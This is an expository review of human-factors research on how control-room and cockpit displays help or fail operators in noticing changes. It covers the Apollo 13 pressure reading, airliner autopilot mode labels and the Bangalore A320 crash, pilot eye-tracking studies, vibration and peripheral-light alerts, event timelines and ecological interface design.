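An overview is a simplified picture of the whole system that stays visible while people work on the details. It can show that something is happening in a part of the plant whose page is closed. Landmarks are features that people recognise from one view to the next, such as a reactor vessel drawn the same way on every diagram. They let a person who opens a page tell at once which part of the plant it covers. When each reading has a fixed position, people don't have to search for it, and with enough practice they may notice that something looks wrong before they have read it.

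Designers can also put related views together. Woods and colleagues recommend arranging data around the questions people need to answer, instead of giving each piece of data only one location, as is usual. For example, a page for checking whether the reactor is losing water would show level, pressure and flow together, even if each also appeared on a page for its own subsystem.

Some displays combine the overview and the details in one picture. Woods and colleagues give an example from planning the air evacuation of patients. Each patient appears as a separate mark, and together the marks show the whole schedule and its bottlenecks. A planner can follow one patient's journey without losing sight of the rest.

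Lintern and Motavalli describe another evacuation system that shows the value of such a picture more clearly. The US military introduced software that scheduled evacuations automatically, and for large problems it produced better schedules with less effort. But urgent requests often forced staff to divert an aircraft and crew. When staff made the schedules by hand, they had incidentally learned where there was spare capacity and where plans might conflict. With the new system they no longer picked up this knowledge, which a better list of individual flights would not have replaced, and they were poorly prepared when they had to adjust a schedule.

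Another approach is to accept the small window and make it easier to move between views. *Effective View Navigation* (Furnas, 1997) sets out three requirements for large information structures: each view must be small, people must be able to reach any target in a few steps, and they must be able to discover the route. The first two are fairly easy to satisfy together. If every page has ten links to new pages, three steps are enough to reach 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000, pages. The third is harder, because at each step the labels have to show which of the ten links leads towards the target.

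All three requirements apply to someone who already knows what they are looking for, so good navigation makes it easier to get data on request but does not by itself pass the noticing test. An overview might pass it if it shows the right things.

The Apollo 13 mission in 1970 shows the danger of that condition. When one of the spacecraft's oxygen tanks exploded, the controller responsible for the system was monitoring a screen in mission control that showed the tank's pressure. Woods and colleagues, who take the details from Murray and Cox's history, report that the reading was 996 pounds per square inch, high but within accepted limits. One second later it peaked at 1,008, and three seconds after that it was down to 19. Two of the 54 changing numbers on the display had behaved abnormally, but nobody noticed during those seconds. The team took 54 minutes to realise that an explosion had caused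 the many problems they were seeing.

The screen showed all 54 numbers at once, so the controller did not have to go through pages or menus to find the crucial reading. But a number that has just fallen by 98 per cent looks much like one that has changed only in its last digit. A graph of the pressure over those few seconds would have shown a sudden drop. Displaying more data at once can therefore remove the keyhole effect without making the event easier to notice.

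### What experiments say about overviews and large displays

Researchers on human-computer interaction have tested some of these remedies directly, mostly with maps, documents and databases. *Navigational Techniques to Improve the Display of Large Two-Dimensional Spaces* (Beard and Walker, 1989), for example, starts from the familiar problem of diagrams and other layouts far too large for a computer display.

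Overviews have clearly helped users in some studies. In 2000, Chris North and Ben Shneiderman found that people completed tasks 30 to 80 per cent faster, depending on the task, when they had an overview linked to a detailed view. The link helps because selecting an item in the overview brings up its details, so the user doesn't have to search for them.

The results for zooming are less favourable to overviews. In an experiment published in 2002 by Kasper Hornbæk, Benjamin Bederson and Catherine Plaisant, 32 people carried out navigation and browsing tasks on two zoomable maps, with and without a small overview. The overview made no difference to how many tasks they got right. Four in five preferred having it and said it helped them keep track of where they were, but participants were faster without it on one of the maps. That map was organised in levels, with new features and labels appearing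 as people zoomed in, and the researchers suspected that these gave enough guidance to make the overview unnecessary. Switching between the overview and the main map also took time and effort.

This fits the idea of visual momentum quite well. People need to know where they are and where they can go next, but an overview is only one way to show them. If the main view already shows this, a second window gives them one more thing to look at. The finding is also a reason not to judge a display by users' preferences alone.

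Large displays seem to offer a more direct remedy, since they make the keyhole bigger. Earlier research on large, high-resolution displays had been inconclusive about when they help. Ruddle and colleagues (2015) had people search maps on three displays, the smallest with 2 million pixels and 0.4 metres wide, the largest with 54 million pixels and 3 metres wide. People found densely distributed targets no faster on the largest display, as one would expect, since even a small window will usually contain a target when targets are everywhere. Any advantage of the large display came with sparse targets, because a person using a small window has to search through many empty views to find one.

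A fault in a well-run plant is more like a sparse target than a dense one, so the result for dense targets is only weak evidence against the keyhole effect. It does show that the benefit of a bigger window depends on the task, so designers cannot assume that a bigger window will help in a control room.

Another pair of experiments isolated the effect of a display's physical size from how much of the viewer's field of vision it fills. *With Similar Visual Angles Larger Displays Improve Performance on Spatial Task* compared a large projected wall display with a desktop monitor, placing people further from the wall so that both displays filled the same visual angle. People did about 26 per cent better on a spatial orientation task with the large display, but their reading comprehension did not differ significantly. The second experiment suggested that the large display gave people a greater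 sense of being present in the scene, so that they imagined turning themselves rather than an object.

The wall took up no more of the viewers' peripheral vision than the monitor did, so a wider view cannot explain the 26 per cent improvement. The result is therefore not evidence that operators need wider views.

Most of these experiments are also limited as tests of Woods's claim, because the researchers tell participants what to find and measure how quickly or accurately they find it, whereas the claim concerns people who are busy with one thing when something else starts to go wrong. In a fairer test, researchers would start an unannounced fault on one page while operators were busy with another, and compare how soon they noticed it with and without an overview.

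Practice can make up for some of what a display lacks. The anaesthetists found a workable layout without any overview from the designers, and the zooming experiment shows that people can do well without one if the material itself guides them. Jennifer Watts-Perotti and Woods examined the skills of practised users in their 1999 paper *How Experienced Users Avoid Getting Lost in Large Display Networks*. The anaesthetists arranged their work so that they would seldom have to move through the menus during a crisis, rather than becoming expert at doing so. This protected them as long as the data they needed was in the layout they had chosen beforehand.

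## Mode displays on airliners and the changes pilots miss

The labels that show an airliner's modes avoid the keyhole effect because they have a fixed place on the main flight display in front of each pilot, and nobody has to open a page to see them. But a fixed place in plain view isn't enough to make data observable. Woods and Sarter chose these labels as their example of very low observability after several years of asking pilots about them and watching pilots use them.

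### What the labels show

Pilots spend most of a modern airline flight supervising automation. They enter instructions into a flight management system, a group of linked computers that can fly a planned route from take-off to landing. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe the version on the Boeing 737-300, an early "glass cockpit" aircraft with screens in place of many dials.

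When pilots have time to plan, they type a route with altitudes and speeds into a keyboard unit, then engage modes that follow it, such as vertical navigation. If air traffic control asks for a quick change, they instead dial a new heading, altitude, airspeed or rate of climb on a separate panel and engage a simpler mode that uses only that target. The system offers at least five ways to change altitude.

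Flight mode annunciations are short text labels that show which modes are on. One label shows the pitch mode, which controls climb and descent. Another shows the roll mode, which controls the course, and a third shows what the autothrottle is doing with the engines. Some labels show "armed" modes, which will take over when a certain condition is met.

A label names the mode, but the pilot has to know how the aircraft behaves in it. Vertical speed mode and level change mode, for example, can both make the aircraft climb. In vertical speed mode, the autopilot raises or lowers the nose to hold the rate of climb the pilot has set, while the autothrottle adjusts the engines to hold the airspeed. In level change mode, the autopilot raises or lowers the nose to hold the airspeed, and the rate of climb varies as a result. If a pilot sets too steep a climb in vertical speed mode, the aircraft slows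 down, and the automation switches to level change mode to protect the airspeed. The rate of climb can then change dramatically without any new input from the pilots.

The mode change is a sensible safeguard, and the labels change with it. But the pilot has to notice that one abbreviation has replaced another and remember how the new mode behaves.

Modes can also change the meaning of what a pilot enters. Sarter and Woods describe an airliner on which pilots set either a rate of descent or an angle of descent in the same window, depending on the display mode. In that window, a rate of 2,500 feet a minute looks almost the same as an angle of 2.5 degrees. At a ground speed of 140 knots, an angle of 2.5 degrees loses only about 620 feet a minute, so a pilot who meant to set that angle but was in the rate mode could command a descent about four times as fast as intended.

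### An indirect mode change at Bangalore

In 1990 an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore, India. According to Sarter and Woods, the pilot had put the aircraft into open descent mode without realising it. In that mode the engines go to idle, and the automation maintains airspeed by lowering the nose.

To start an open descent deliberately, the pilot selected a lower altitude and then pulled the altitude knob. Pulling the speed knob also started one if the aircraft was in expedite mode. When the aircraft came within 200 feet of the selected altitude, it entered altitude acquisition mode to level off. If the pilot selected a lower altitude during that phase, an open descent began immediately, without a pull on the knob. Sarter and Woods think the open descent at Bangalore began this way.

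| What happened | Vertical mode in force | What the pilots had to work out |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft came within 200 feet of the selected altitude | Altitude acquisition | Selecting an altitude would now change the mode as well as the target |
| The pilot selected a lower altitude | Open descent | The engines would go to idle, and the nose would control the airspeed |
| The aircraft kept descending | Open descent | The automation was ignoring the programmed altitude limits and would not level off in time |

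Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered what had happened, but the engines were at idle and could not build up thrust in time. The labels had shown the mode change when it happened, but a pilot who expected only a number to change had no special reason to read them during one of the busiest parts of the flight.

This mode change was indirect because the pilot had given an instruction about altitude and none about the mode. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know the aircraft was within 200 feet of the earlier target.

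The crash meets all three of Woods and Sarter's conditions for a likely automation surprise. The automation changed mode without an immediate instruction to do so. The pilot apparently had a gap in understanding, since this way of entering open descent is easy to forget. Feedback was also weak, because the labels named the new mode but did not show where it was taking the aircraft. A display of the predicted path, hitting the ground short of the runway, would have required much less inference.

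Woods and Sarter did not count how often surprises occur when only one or two of the conditions are present, so their work does not show how much each contributes. The conditions also reinforce one another. Sarter and Woods point out that pilots learn how automation behaves partly by watching it, so weak feedback leaves gaps in their understanding that experience would otherwise fill.

### Surveys and simulator studies

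Earl Wiener, who studied airline crews in the 1980s, reported that the most common questions in glass cockpits were what the automation was doing, why it did that, and what it would do next. In Wiener's survey of Boeing 757 pilots, about 55 per cent of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that the automation still surprised them. About 20 per cent agreed that they did not understand some of its modes and features.

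In a study published in 1992, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline to learn what surprised them about the automation, and 135 replied. The replies included 28 reports of "uncommanded" mode changes, most often the switch from vertical speed to level change. Another 38 concerned the logic of vertical navigation, and many pilots could not picture the path it calculated. Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews train for the aircraft. The crews soon learned the standard tasks, but even in the last sessions many had trouble explaining how the parts of the system affected one another.

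The survey had a response rate of 15 per cent and cannot show how common surprises were, because pilots who had experienced them may have been more likely to answer. It is useful for its list of trouble spots, which Sarter and Woods then built into an experiment published in 1994. Twenty pilots each flew for an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco on a training simulator. Fourteen had experience of the aircraft, and six were finishing their training. Fewer than six of the twenty had difficulty with any of the routine tasks.

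The pilots did much worse on other parts of the flight. Just before take-off, the researchers asked them how they would abandon it at 40 knots. At that speed, the autothrottle is still driving the engines towards take-off thrust, so if the pilot pulls the throttles back without disconnecting it, the throttles will move forward again. Sixteen pilots left out this step. One of the four who included it was following what he believed to be standard procedure and did not know the reason for it.

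The display shows "N1", a measure of engine speed, while the autothrottle controls the throttles. At 64 knots "THR HOLD" replaces it, and the pilot can then move the throttles freely. Only five pilots expected to see both labels during the take-off run, and three could not predict either. The wording may not help, because "throttle hold" could easily suggest that the automation is holding the throttles and the pilot cannot move them.

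Later in the flight, when the aircraft was at about 3,000 feet, the researchers cut off the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The glideslope indicator and the guidance bars disappeared from the main display, but the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. A warning flag appeared only on the standby instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to notice anything was wrong, even though they were looking directly at the main display. An ordinary approach from that height lasts only about four minutes. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing information from a display may be a poor way to signal a fault.

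Experience helped with some of the tasks. Five of the six trainees entered a new target at least once and then forgot to engage a mode that would pursue it, compared with two of the fourteen experienced pilots. None of the trainees could describe what happens after too steep a climb in vertical speed mode, but neither could five of the experienced pilots, and this was the change that pilots in the survey had complained about most. The pilots also discovered gaps in their knowledge during the session, and one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

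The researchers chose events they expected to be difficult, so these failure rates are not estimates for ordinary flights. Some tests were questions about hypothetical events, and a pilot who forgets a step when answering might remember it when the throttles start to move. The glideslope failure is stronger evidence in this respect because pilots faced it in the simulator.

All of this came from one Boeing aircraft. Sarter and Woods next studied the Airbus A320, which had a different design and more independent automation. In 1997 they published a collection of surprises reported by A320 pilots, in the paper that also introduced the noticing test. They followed it with simulated full flights in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Sarter and Woods, 2000). Mode errors and surprises occurred on the A320 as well, so they were not limited to one manufacturer's design. Pilots also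 seemed to have more opportunities to step in late or not at all.

Simple devices such as word processors do little until somebody presses a button, so most mode errors on them are wrong actions. An aircraft can fly for hours without further instructions and may be in the wrong mode for much of that time, in which case the pilot's error is failing to intervene. It is therefore more important for aircraft displays to alert pilots who would otherwise see no reason to act.

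### Not looking, or looking without understanding

A pilot who misses a mode change may not have looked at the label, or may have looked and not understood it. The earlier studies could not reliably distinguish these two cases. In *What's it doing now?*, a talk for Boeing, Mumaw (2000) asked whether monitoring breaks down because pilots scan their displays badly or because they do not know what to expect of the system. His team had just collected data from ten captains and ten first officers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for one of two American airlines.

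Each pilot flew for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator that tracked their eye movements. Instructions from air traffic control repeatedly took the aircraft out of its planned modes. At certain points the researchers also changed a label artificially to see whether the pilot would notice. After the flight, each pilot took a test of their knowledge of the modes.

In a study published in 2007, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens found that pilots watched basic flight data, such as airspeed and altitude, much more than the mode labels. The pilots often failed to check that a mode they had selected was on, and often missed automatic mode changes.

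Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, give the figures for an event in which an aircraft was cruising in a mode labelled VNAV ALT. It had to be in VNAV PTH to descend as planned. In VNAV ALT, it would stay at its altitude when it reached the descent point. Before the descent point, the aircraft behaves much the same in both modes, so the label was the main sign of trouble.

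| What the pilot did before the descent point | Pilots |
|---|---|
| Made sure that the aircraft was in VNAV PTH | 4 |
| Looked at the VNAV ALT label but did not change the mode | 9 |
| Did neither | 7 |

Nine of the sixteen pilots who failed to prevent the problem had looked at the label that indicated it, and seven had not, so each explanation is true of some pilots. Many of those whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and could not explain the failure.

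The nine may include pilots who never took in the label, pilots who took it in but did not know what it meant, and pilots who knew but failed to apply the knowledge in time. Mumaw and Billman warn that pilots can look at a display while thinking about something else, such as a complicated radio message or an upcoming holiday. People also overlook things they do not expect, even when looking straight at them. Pilots may notice some changes in their peripheral vision, but they are unlikely to notice the difference between the letters ALT and PTH that way.

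These possibilities call for different remedies. A flashing label might get the attention of the seven who did not look, but it would do little to help a pilot who reads "VNAV ALT" and doesn't realize anything is wrong. That pilot needs a display that shows what the airplane will do, such as a predicted path that stays level past the descent point.

The autothrottle label HOLD raises the same difficulty. Mumaw and Billman explain that it means the autothrottle will not manage airspeed. The word is easy to read, but a pilot has to know what it means. Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, had its autothrottle in this mode as it slowed dangerously on its approach to San Francisco in 2013, and it struck a sea wall short of the runway.

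The labels are always on the screen, but using them is somewhat like using information given on request. Automatic mode changes are infrequent during much of a flight, so Sarter and Woods expect pilots to predict when a change is due and look then, rather than stare at the labels. This works for a change the pilot has planned. For an indirect change, the pilot has to think of looking without any prompt, much as an operator has to think of opening a page.

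### How crews find out

Woods and Sarter found a pattern in which the aircraft's behaviour alerts the crew before the displays do, and one pilot in the 1992 survey described a typical case. The crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They did so without changing the cruise altitude in the keyboard unit. When they reached the point for descent, the aircraft stayed level. By the time they worked out why, they had passed that point and their airspeed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. Once they started the descent, the automation put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control and took the aircraft to its maximum speed.

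The explanation, a wrong number on a page of the keyboard unit, was already available, but the crew looked for it only after the aircraft failed to descend.

Relying on the aircraft's behaviour is reasonable, because airspeed and altitude matter in every mode, and a pilot who watches them closely will catch many errors, whatever their cause. But this takes time, and an aircraft flying at 450 knots covers 15 nautical miles in two minutes. If it stays level when it should be descending at the normal rate of about 300 feet per mile, a crew that notices two minutes late is already 4,500 feet too high.

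The surveys alone are weak evidence that displays seldom reveal the mismatch. A pilot who sees the wrong mode on a label and corrects it is not much surprised and will probably not report a surprise, so the reports leave out many of the occasions when the labels worked. The 747 study avoids this problem for one event because it includes every pilot who faced it. Only four of the twenty corrected the mode before the aircraft's behavior could reveal the error.

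Woods and Sarter describe such mismatches as easy to find in simulators, occasional and usually harmless in service, and very rarely part of an accident. They credit pilots' expertise with preventing much of the harm. Crews avoid modes they distrust, pass warnings to one another, and switch to simpler modes when time is short.

### Complacency, discipline, training or complexity

Other explanations for the same lapses put less of the blame on the display. Each implies a different expectation about which pilots will miss a change, and a different remedy.

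| Explanation | Which changes pilots should miss | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency: pilots trust the automation too much to check it | Those on systems that have long been reliable; pilots who do look should catch them | Remind pilots that automation fails |
| Poor monitoring discipline: pilots do not follow a proper scan | Those on displays they neglect, whatever they know about the modes | Rules for scanning and calling out labels |
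| Inadequate training: pilots do not know the modes well enough | Those involving modes they know least, even if they look | More and better training |
| Excessive complexity: there are too many modes, with too many interactions | Those caused by rare combinations, even among experienced pilots | Fewer and simpler modes |
| Weak feedback: the display leaves too much to work out | Those shown only by a small label, even among attentive, trained pilots | Better displays |

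Complacency is a poor general explanation of the 747 results. The pilots kept a close watch on airspeed and altitude, so they had not stopped paying attention to the flight. Nine also looked at the critical label, which is more than one would expect if pilots trusted the automation without checking it. The pilots may still have trusted the automation's choice of modes in particular. The researchers cannot rule this out because they recorded behaviour, eye movements and knowledge but did not measure trust.

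Judging pilots complacent also requires knowing how often they should check the mode display. Mumaw noted in 2000 that pilots had no clear guidance on how to monitor a glass cockpit, and that nobody had documented how they normally scanned one. Without such a standard, a pilot called complacent may only have been looking elsewhere when the mode label changed.

There is more evidence for poor monitoring discipline, because pilots often did fail to check the labels. An American industry group, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, analysed 18 accidents and incidents in which crews lost track of the state of their aircraft. Mumaw and Billman report that in every one, the crew's attention had moved away from the flight path beforehand. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the group picked events in which awareness had failed and did not compare them with the many flights on which attention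 wanders and nothing happens. The analyses also found other contributors, including poor alerts and poor understanding of the automation.

Lapses may also have more to do with human limits than with discipline. *Mission Impossible?*, a UC Santa Barbara paper by Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler, describes a study in which 16 airline pilots monitored a routine simulated flight. Watching without a break drained the pilots, interruptions gave relief but also caused lapses, and their minds wandered even when nothing else interfered. Pilots seem able to concentrate for a short period when they know that it matters. This helps them catch changes they expect, but an indirect change comes without warning, so they don't know when to concentrate.

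The second pilot in a crew may not catch what the first misses, because both may be looking at the same things. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews and suggested that this overlap may explain some of the monitoring called "inadequate" after accidents. If so, two conscientious pilots can leave the same label unread, and urging each of them to look harder will not necessarily help, but dividing the displays between them might.

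Training clearly affects how well pilots understand the modes. In the 1992 survey, 54 per cent of pilots new to glass cockpits agreed that there were modes they did not understand, compared with 11 per cent of those who had flown one before, though the second group had only 19 pilots. Mumaw's talk described training that taught pilots how to operate the automation but not why it behaved as it did or when to use each mode. Airlines expected them to learn the rest in service, where feedback was poor and teachers were scarce. Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* says that pilots must know how the system interacts with its environment, but not the intricacies of its engineering.

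Teaching pilots more facts about the modes may not be enough. In the take-off test, 15 per cent of the pilots could describe what the autothrottle was doing but did not use this knowledge when they explained how to stop. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, and they recommend practice in situations where pilots have to use what they know. NASA researchers have since worked on training for monitoring itself. *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020) treats monitoring as a cycle in which pilots direct their attention by asking questions about the aircraft's situation. *The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance* (Billman, Mumaw and colleagues, 2021) applied this approach in a study of pilots' performance. The approach is more promising than telling pilots to scan harder, because it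 deals with both looking and understanding.

*Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) discusses an accident for which there had been no appropriate training, written guidance or documentation, and which pilots were unlikely to have learned about from experience. Dekker contrasts judging individual pilots against a standard of good performance with studying how the crew and the equipment together made sense of the situation, and how older systems and the culture around them shaped what they could understand. The accident is a strong counterexample to the view that training can always prepare pilots for automation surprises, but a single case does not show how often such accidents happen.

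The remaining explanations are complexity and weak feedback, which the studies cannot separate. Both predict that even experienced pilots would have trouble with indirect changes and rare combinations of modes, as Sarter and Woods found. Separating them would require improving the display while keeping the modes the same, or removing some modes while keeping the display the same. The studies from 1992 to 2007 did neither. They show that trained pilots often made mistakes with this combination of modes and labels, but not how much a better display would have helped.

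Woods and Sarter wanted manufacturers to work on both, and especially to simplify indirect mode changes. But they could see why modes accumulate. Airlines use different modes, each wants its own kept, and manufacturers have different names for modes with the same purpose. Airlines also tend to use improvements in training to shorten the course rather than to produce better pilots.

The choice of remedy has often depended on what could be done soonest. In 2000, Boeing planned to improve training in the short term because new cockpit displays would take longer, and design changes could affect safety only if they went into aircraft already in production. These are reasonable grounds for starting with training, but they are not evidence that poor training was the main cause.

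Regulators have since written some of these concerns into law. A 2006 amendment to the American rules for certifying large airliners requires aircraft to indicate the current mode, any armed modes, and any transitions between them. The position of a switch does not count, because it shows what the pilot asked for and not what the automation is doing. The valve light at Three Mile Island had the same fault. A small text label can satisfy this part of the rule. The amendment also requires manufacturers to minimise crews' confusion about how the system behaves. This requirement is much closer to what Woods and Sarter meant by observability, but it is also much harder for an inspector to check.

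## Experiments on feedback that draws attention to changes

Sarter and two of her students tested how much pilots would benefit from better feedback. They gave pilots the same kinds of mode change but varied how the pilots learned of them, using vibration on the wrist in one experiment and light at the edge of vision in another.

Sarter explains in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* that most cockpit feedback consists of words and numbers that pilots have to look at directly, so it competes with everything else they have to look at. A signal to the skin or to peripheral vision can reach them while their eyes are busy. Sarter takes three criteria for such signals from Woods. People should be able to pick up the signal while doing other things, learn something from it about why it matters, and judge it without giving it their full attention.

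### Vibration on the wrist

Aaron Sklar and Sarter published the vibration experiment in 1999. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) reports that the participants were 21 certified flight instructors with an average of more than 600 hours' flying experience. A third of them had only visual cues, a third had only a vibration from a small device worn like a wristwatch, and the rest had both.

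The pilots flew a desktop simulator of a modern airliner and had to report mode changes that nobody had commanded. A vibration on the inner wrist meant the autothrottle had changed mode, and one on the outer wrist meant the roll mode had changed. Meanwhile, they had other work, which ranged from watching the autopilot fly to managing the automation themselves, and had to look out for events such as nearby traffic.

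Pilots with only visual cues detected 83 per cent of the changes, while both vibration groups detected nearly all of them. Pilots with vibration responded to one event in about two seconds, compared with about five for the others, but for most other events the difference was about a second. Vibration helped most when pilots were busy managing the automation, and it did not make them worse at holding their flight path or spotting traffic. They misinterpreted only 7 of 168 changes, about 4 per cent.

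These results are good, but the pilots knew that detecting mode changes was part of their job, which may be why even the group without vibration did so well. In the 747 study, nobody had told the pilots to watch for a wrong mode, and only four of twenty corrected it in time, though they also had to understand what the label meant. Sklar and Sarter showed that vibration helps people detect a kind of event they are already looking for, which is less than the noticing test requires.

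### Light at the edge of vision

Mark Nikolic and Sarter (2001), again testing instructor pilots, compared the usual mode labels with a more conspicuous version and with a strip of light across the bottom of both monitors. Both alternatives used colour to show which of two kinds of change had occurred.

Pilots detected significantly more changes and responded faster with either alternative than with the usual labels. Neither alternative interfered with their other visual tasks any more than the labels did. Pilots misidentified one of the 576 changes in the two alternative conditions. The 576 include changes they missed, but even if they had missed half, they would have misidentified only one of the 288 they detected.

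The more conspicuous label worked better than Woods and Sarter suggested in 1998, when they wrote that minor tuning of the mode labels was unlikely to improve feedback much. But pilots with the new visual cues still missed a considerable number of changes when their workload was high, while pilots with the vibration hardly ever missed one. A follow-up experiment by Orr, Nikolic and Sarter partly explained this by showing that people were significantly worse at detecting a cue when it appeared among moving objects of a similar colour, as it would on most modern flight decks.

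### Whether the information stayed the same

Detection could improve because of the feedback's new form or because of something else added with it. The experiments differ in how well they separate these two causes.

| Comparison | What differed besides the form |
|---|---|
| Vibration alone against the mode label | The vibration gave less information, because the label also named the new mode |
| Vibration and label against the label alone | Pilots had a second signal for the same event |
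| Conspicuous label against the usual label | The signal was stronger, and its colour identified the kind of change |
| Strip of light against the usual label | The signal was much larger and in a new place |
| Vibration on the thigh against an arrow on the screen | Nothing much, since both indicated one of eight directions |

Sklar and Sarter's most informative group received vibration alone. These pilots had less information than those with the label but detected more changes, so extra information cannot explain the improvement. The strength of the signal might explain it, because a vibration on the wrist is harder to ignore than a few letters on a screen. The experiment cannot separate the effect of touch from the effect of a stronger signal.

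The comparison on the thigh comes from an experiment by Salzer and Oron-Gilad (2015), summarised in *Use of Tactile Alerts in Urban Air Mobility Vehicles* (Haneji, Leung and colleagues, 2023). People steering a simulated aircraft had to respond to directional alerts given by an arrow in the middle of the compass display, a vibration at one of eight points around the thigh, or both. They responded slightly faster to the vibration (1.5 seconds) than to the arrow (1.7 seconds). Their accuracy was about the same with either alone, at 82 per cent for the vibration and 85 per cent for the arrow, but was 95 per cent with both together.

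Vibration therefore seems to work well when it conveys very little information. Matthew Prewett and colleagues pooled experiments on vibration in 2012 and similarly found that vibrating alerts worked well as replacements for visual alerts, but vibrating direction cues did not improve on visual ones. This limits how much such cues can improve observability. A pilot who feels a buzz on the inner wrist knows that the autothrottle has changed mode and does not have to decide when to look, but still has to read the label, remember what HOLD means and work out what the aircraft will do.

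### A weaker result with an easier task

Haneji and colleagues tested vibration in a simulated air taxi flying between the San Francisco Ferry Building and the airport. They analysed results from ten students, most of whom had no aviation experience. At three points on each route the autopilot steered off course. Three seconds later it disengaged, and in four of the five conditions the student also felt a vibration on the arms or thighs.

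Averaged over all three deviations, students without vibration began to correct the course 2.4 seconds after the autopilot disengaged, while those with vibration began after 0.6 to 1.2 seconds. This difference was not statistically significant. At the first deviation, the difference was larger and close to significant: students took 3.5 seconds without vibration and less than one second with it. By the third deviation, there was no difference.

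The experiment had only ten participants, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. The task was also simple, since the students had no traffic or radio calls to deal with and could see the vehicle drifting before the vibration began. Haneji and colleagues expect vibration to help more when people are busy, which fits what Sklar and Sarter found.

Touch can also convey information that is hard to see. In *Pilot Flight Simulator Performance Under Distraction and Vibrotactile Situation Awareness*, Mortimer (2024) removed some of the visual instruments in a simulator and found that vibrations conveying the aircraft's orientation reduced the accident rate. The vibrations gave pilots information that had become hard to get by eye, so the result is not evidence that the same information works better through touch than through sight.

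### Timelines of events

Cues like these alert people to changes. Other research aimed to show how changes fit together and whether they were the ones that should have happened.

Scott Potter and Woods proposed event-driven timelines in 1991 for people who manage faults with the help of a diagnostic program. Such programs usually reported their findings as a list of messages. Suppose that a list has these three entries:

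- 10:02:05, valve A commanded open
- 10:02:07, flow in line 1 low
- 10:14:30, pump 2 started

The entries are evenly spaced on the screen, although two seconds separate the first two and more than twelve minutes separate the last two. The reader has to subtract the times to see that the low flow might be related to the valve. A timeline places each event along a time axis, so the first two appear close together with a long gap after them.

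A list has no row for an event that did not happen, but a timeline can show that the event is missing. If valve A should have confirmed by 10:02:10 that it was open, the timeline can show an empty marker at that point. An operator who was checking the pump might notice the marker and realise that the valve never opened. This comes very close to meeting the noticing test, but the computer can draw the marker only if someone has specified what should follow the command.

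The timeline was part of a wider effort on spacecraft and other aerospace systems. Malin, Schreckenghost and colleagues, including Potter and Woods, studied how people manage faults in real time and recommended designing the user interface as part of designing the intelligent system. *Visualization of dynamic processes*, by Potter, Woods and colleagues, describes a fault-management display organised by the functions of the monitored process. The argument for these designs rests mainly on an analysis of what fault managers have to do, and it would be stronger with counts of the unexpected events people notice on a timeline and on a list.

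### Displays built on a model of the process

Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed, takes its expectations from the laws that govern a process. In a water tank, for example, whatever flows in must either flow out or raise the level. If 10 litres a second flow in and 7 flow out, the tank should gain 3 litres a second. If it gains only 1, then 2 litres a second are unaccounted for:

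missing flow = (inflow − outflow) − rate of gain = (10 − 7) − 1 = 2

An ecological display might draw the level next to a line connecting the inflow and the outflow, with a slope that shows how fast the level should be rising. If the level isn't rising at that rate, the operator can see that something is wrong without having thought of a leak. Unlike the rules for the 1202 alarm, this display will reveal any fault that breaks the balance between the flows and the level, even one nobody foresaw.

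Catherine Burns and colleagues tested the approach in 2008 with licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator, comparing ecological displays with traditional ones and with a more modern, user-centred design. The ecological displays gave operators better awareness of the situation in scenarios that no procedure covered, where one would expect a display of the underlying physics to help most. However, the researchers measured awareness by questioning the operators, and questions can themselves direct attention.

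Another kind of display that shows what should happen had a less encouraging result in aviation. A "highway in the sky" draws the planned route as a path or tunnel that the pilot flies along. It resembles the picture of climbs and descents that Woods and Sarter wanted. Vakil (1996) had already begun to develop such a picture in *Development and Evaluation of a Prototype Electronic Vertical Situation Display*, after finding that pilots lacked feedback about the automation's vertical behaviour.

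*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled results from 25 studies of pilots in realistic simulators. Pilots using a highway-in-the-sky display missed 55 per cent of completely surprising events outside the window, such as an aircraft on the runway. Pilots without the display missed 33 per cent.

Wickens and colleagues attribute the difference to attentional tunnelling, in which a compelling display holds the pilot's attention. Some studies tested pilots only with the highway or only without it, so differences between studies may explain part of the gap. But the gap is large, and it shows the danger of judging a display only by the events it depicts. A pilot with the highway would probably notice a departure from the route very quickly, but the noticing test also covers the aircraft on the runway.

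### How to measure observability

The most direct measure is the share of people who notice an unexpected event without being asked to look for it. The event has to be a real surprise, because once something odd has happened, pilots expect more of the same. In the studies that Wickens and colleagues pooled, pilots missed 48 per cent of events that were the first or only surprise in an experiment, and 29 per cent of later surprises. Part of this gap may be due to the highway display, which was more common in the studies of first surprises. For events outside the window, the figures were 50 and 23 per cent.

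Each participant can therefore be completely surprised only once, which makes experiments expensive. By the usual statistical standards, a 5 per cent risk of a false positive and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, the number of people needed for each display is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. To tell 55 per cent from 33 per cent takes about 76 pilots per display, or 152 in all. Sklar and Sarter had 21. They could manage with so few because each pilot faced many changes, but by the second or third the pilots were no longer being surprised.

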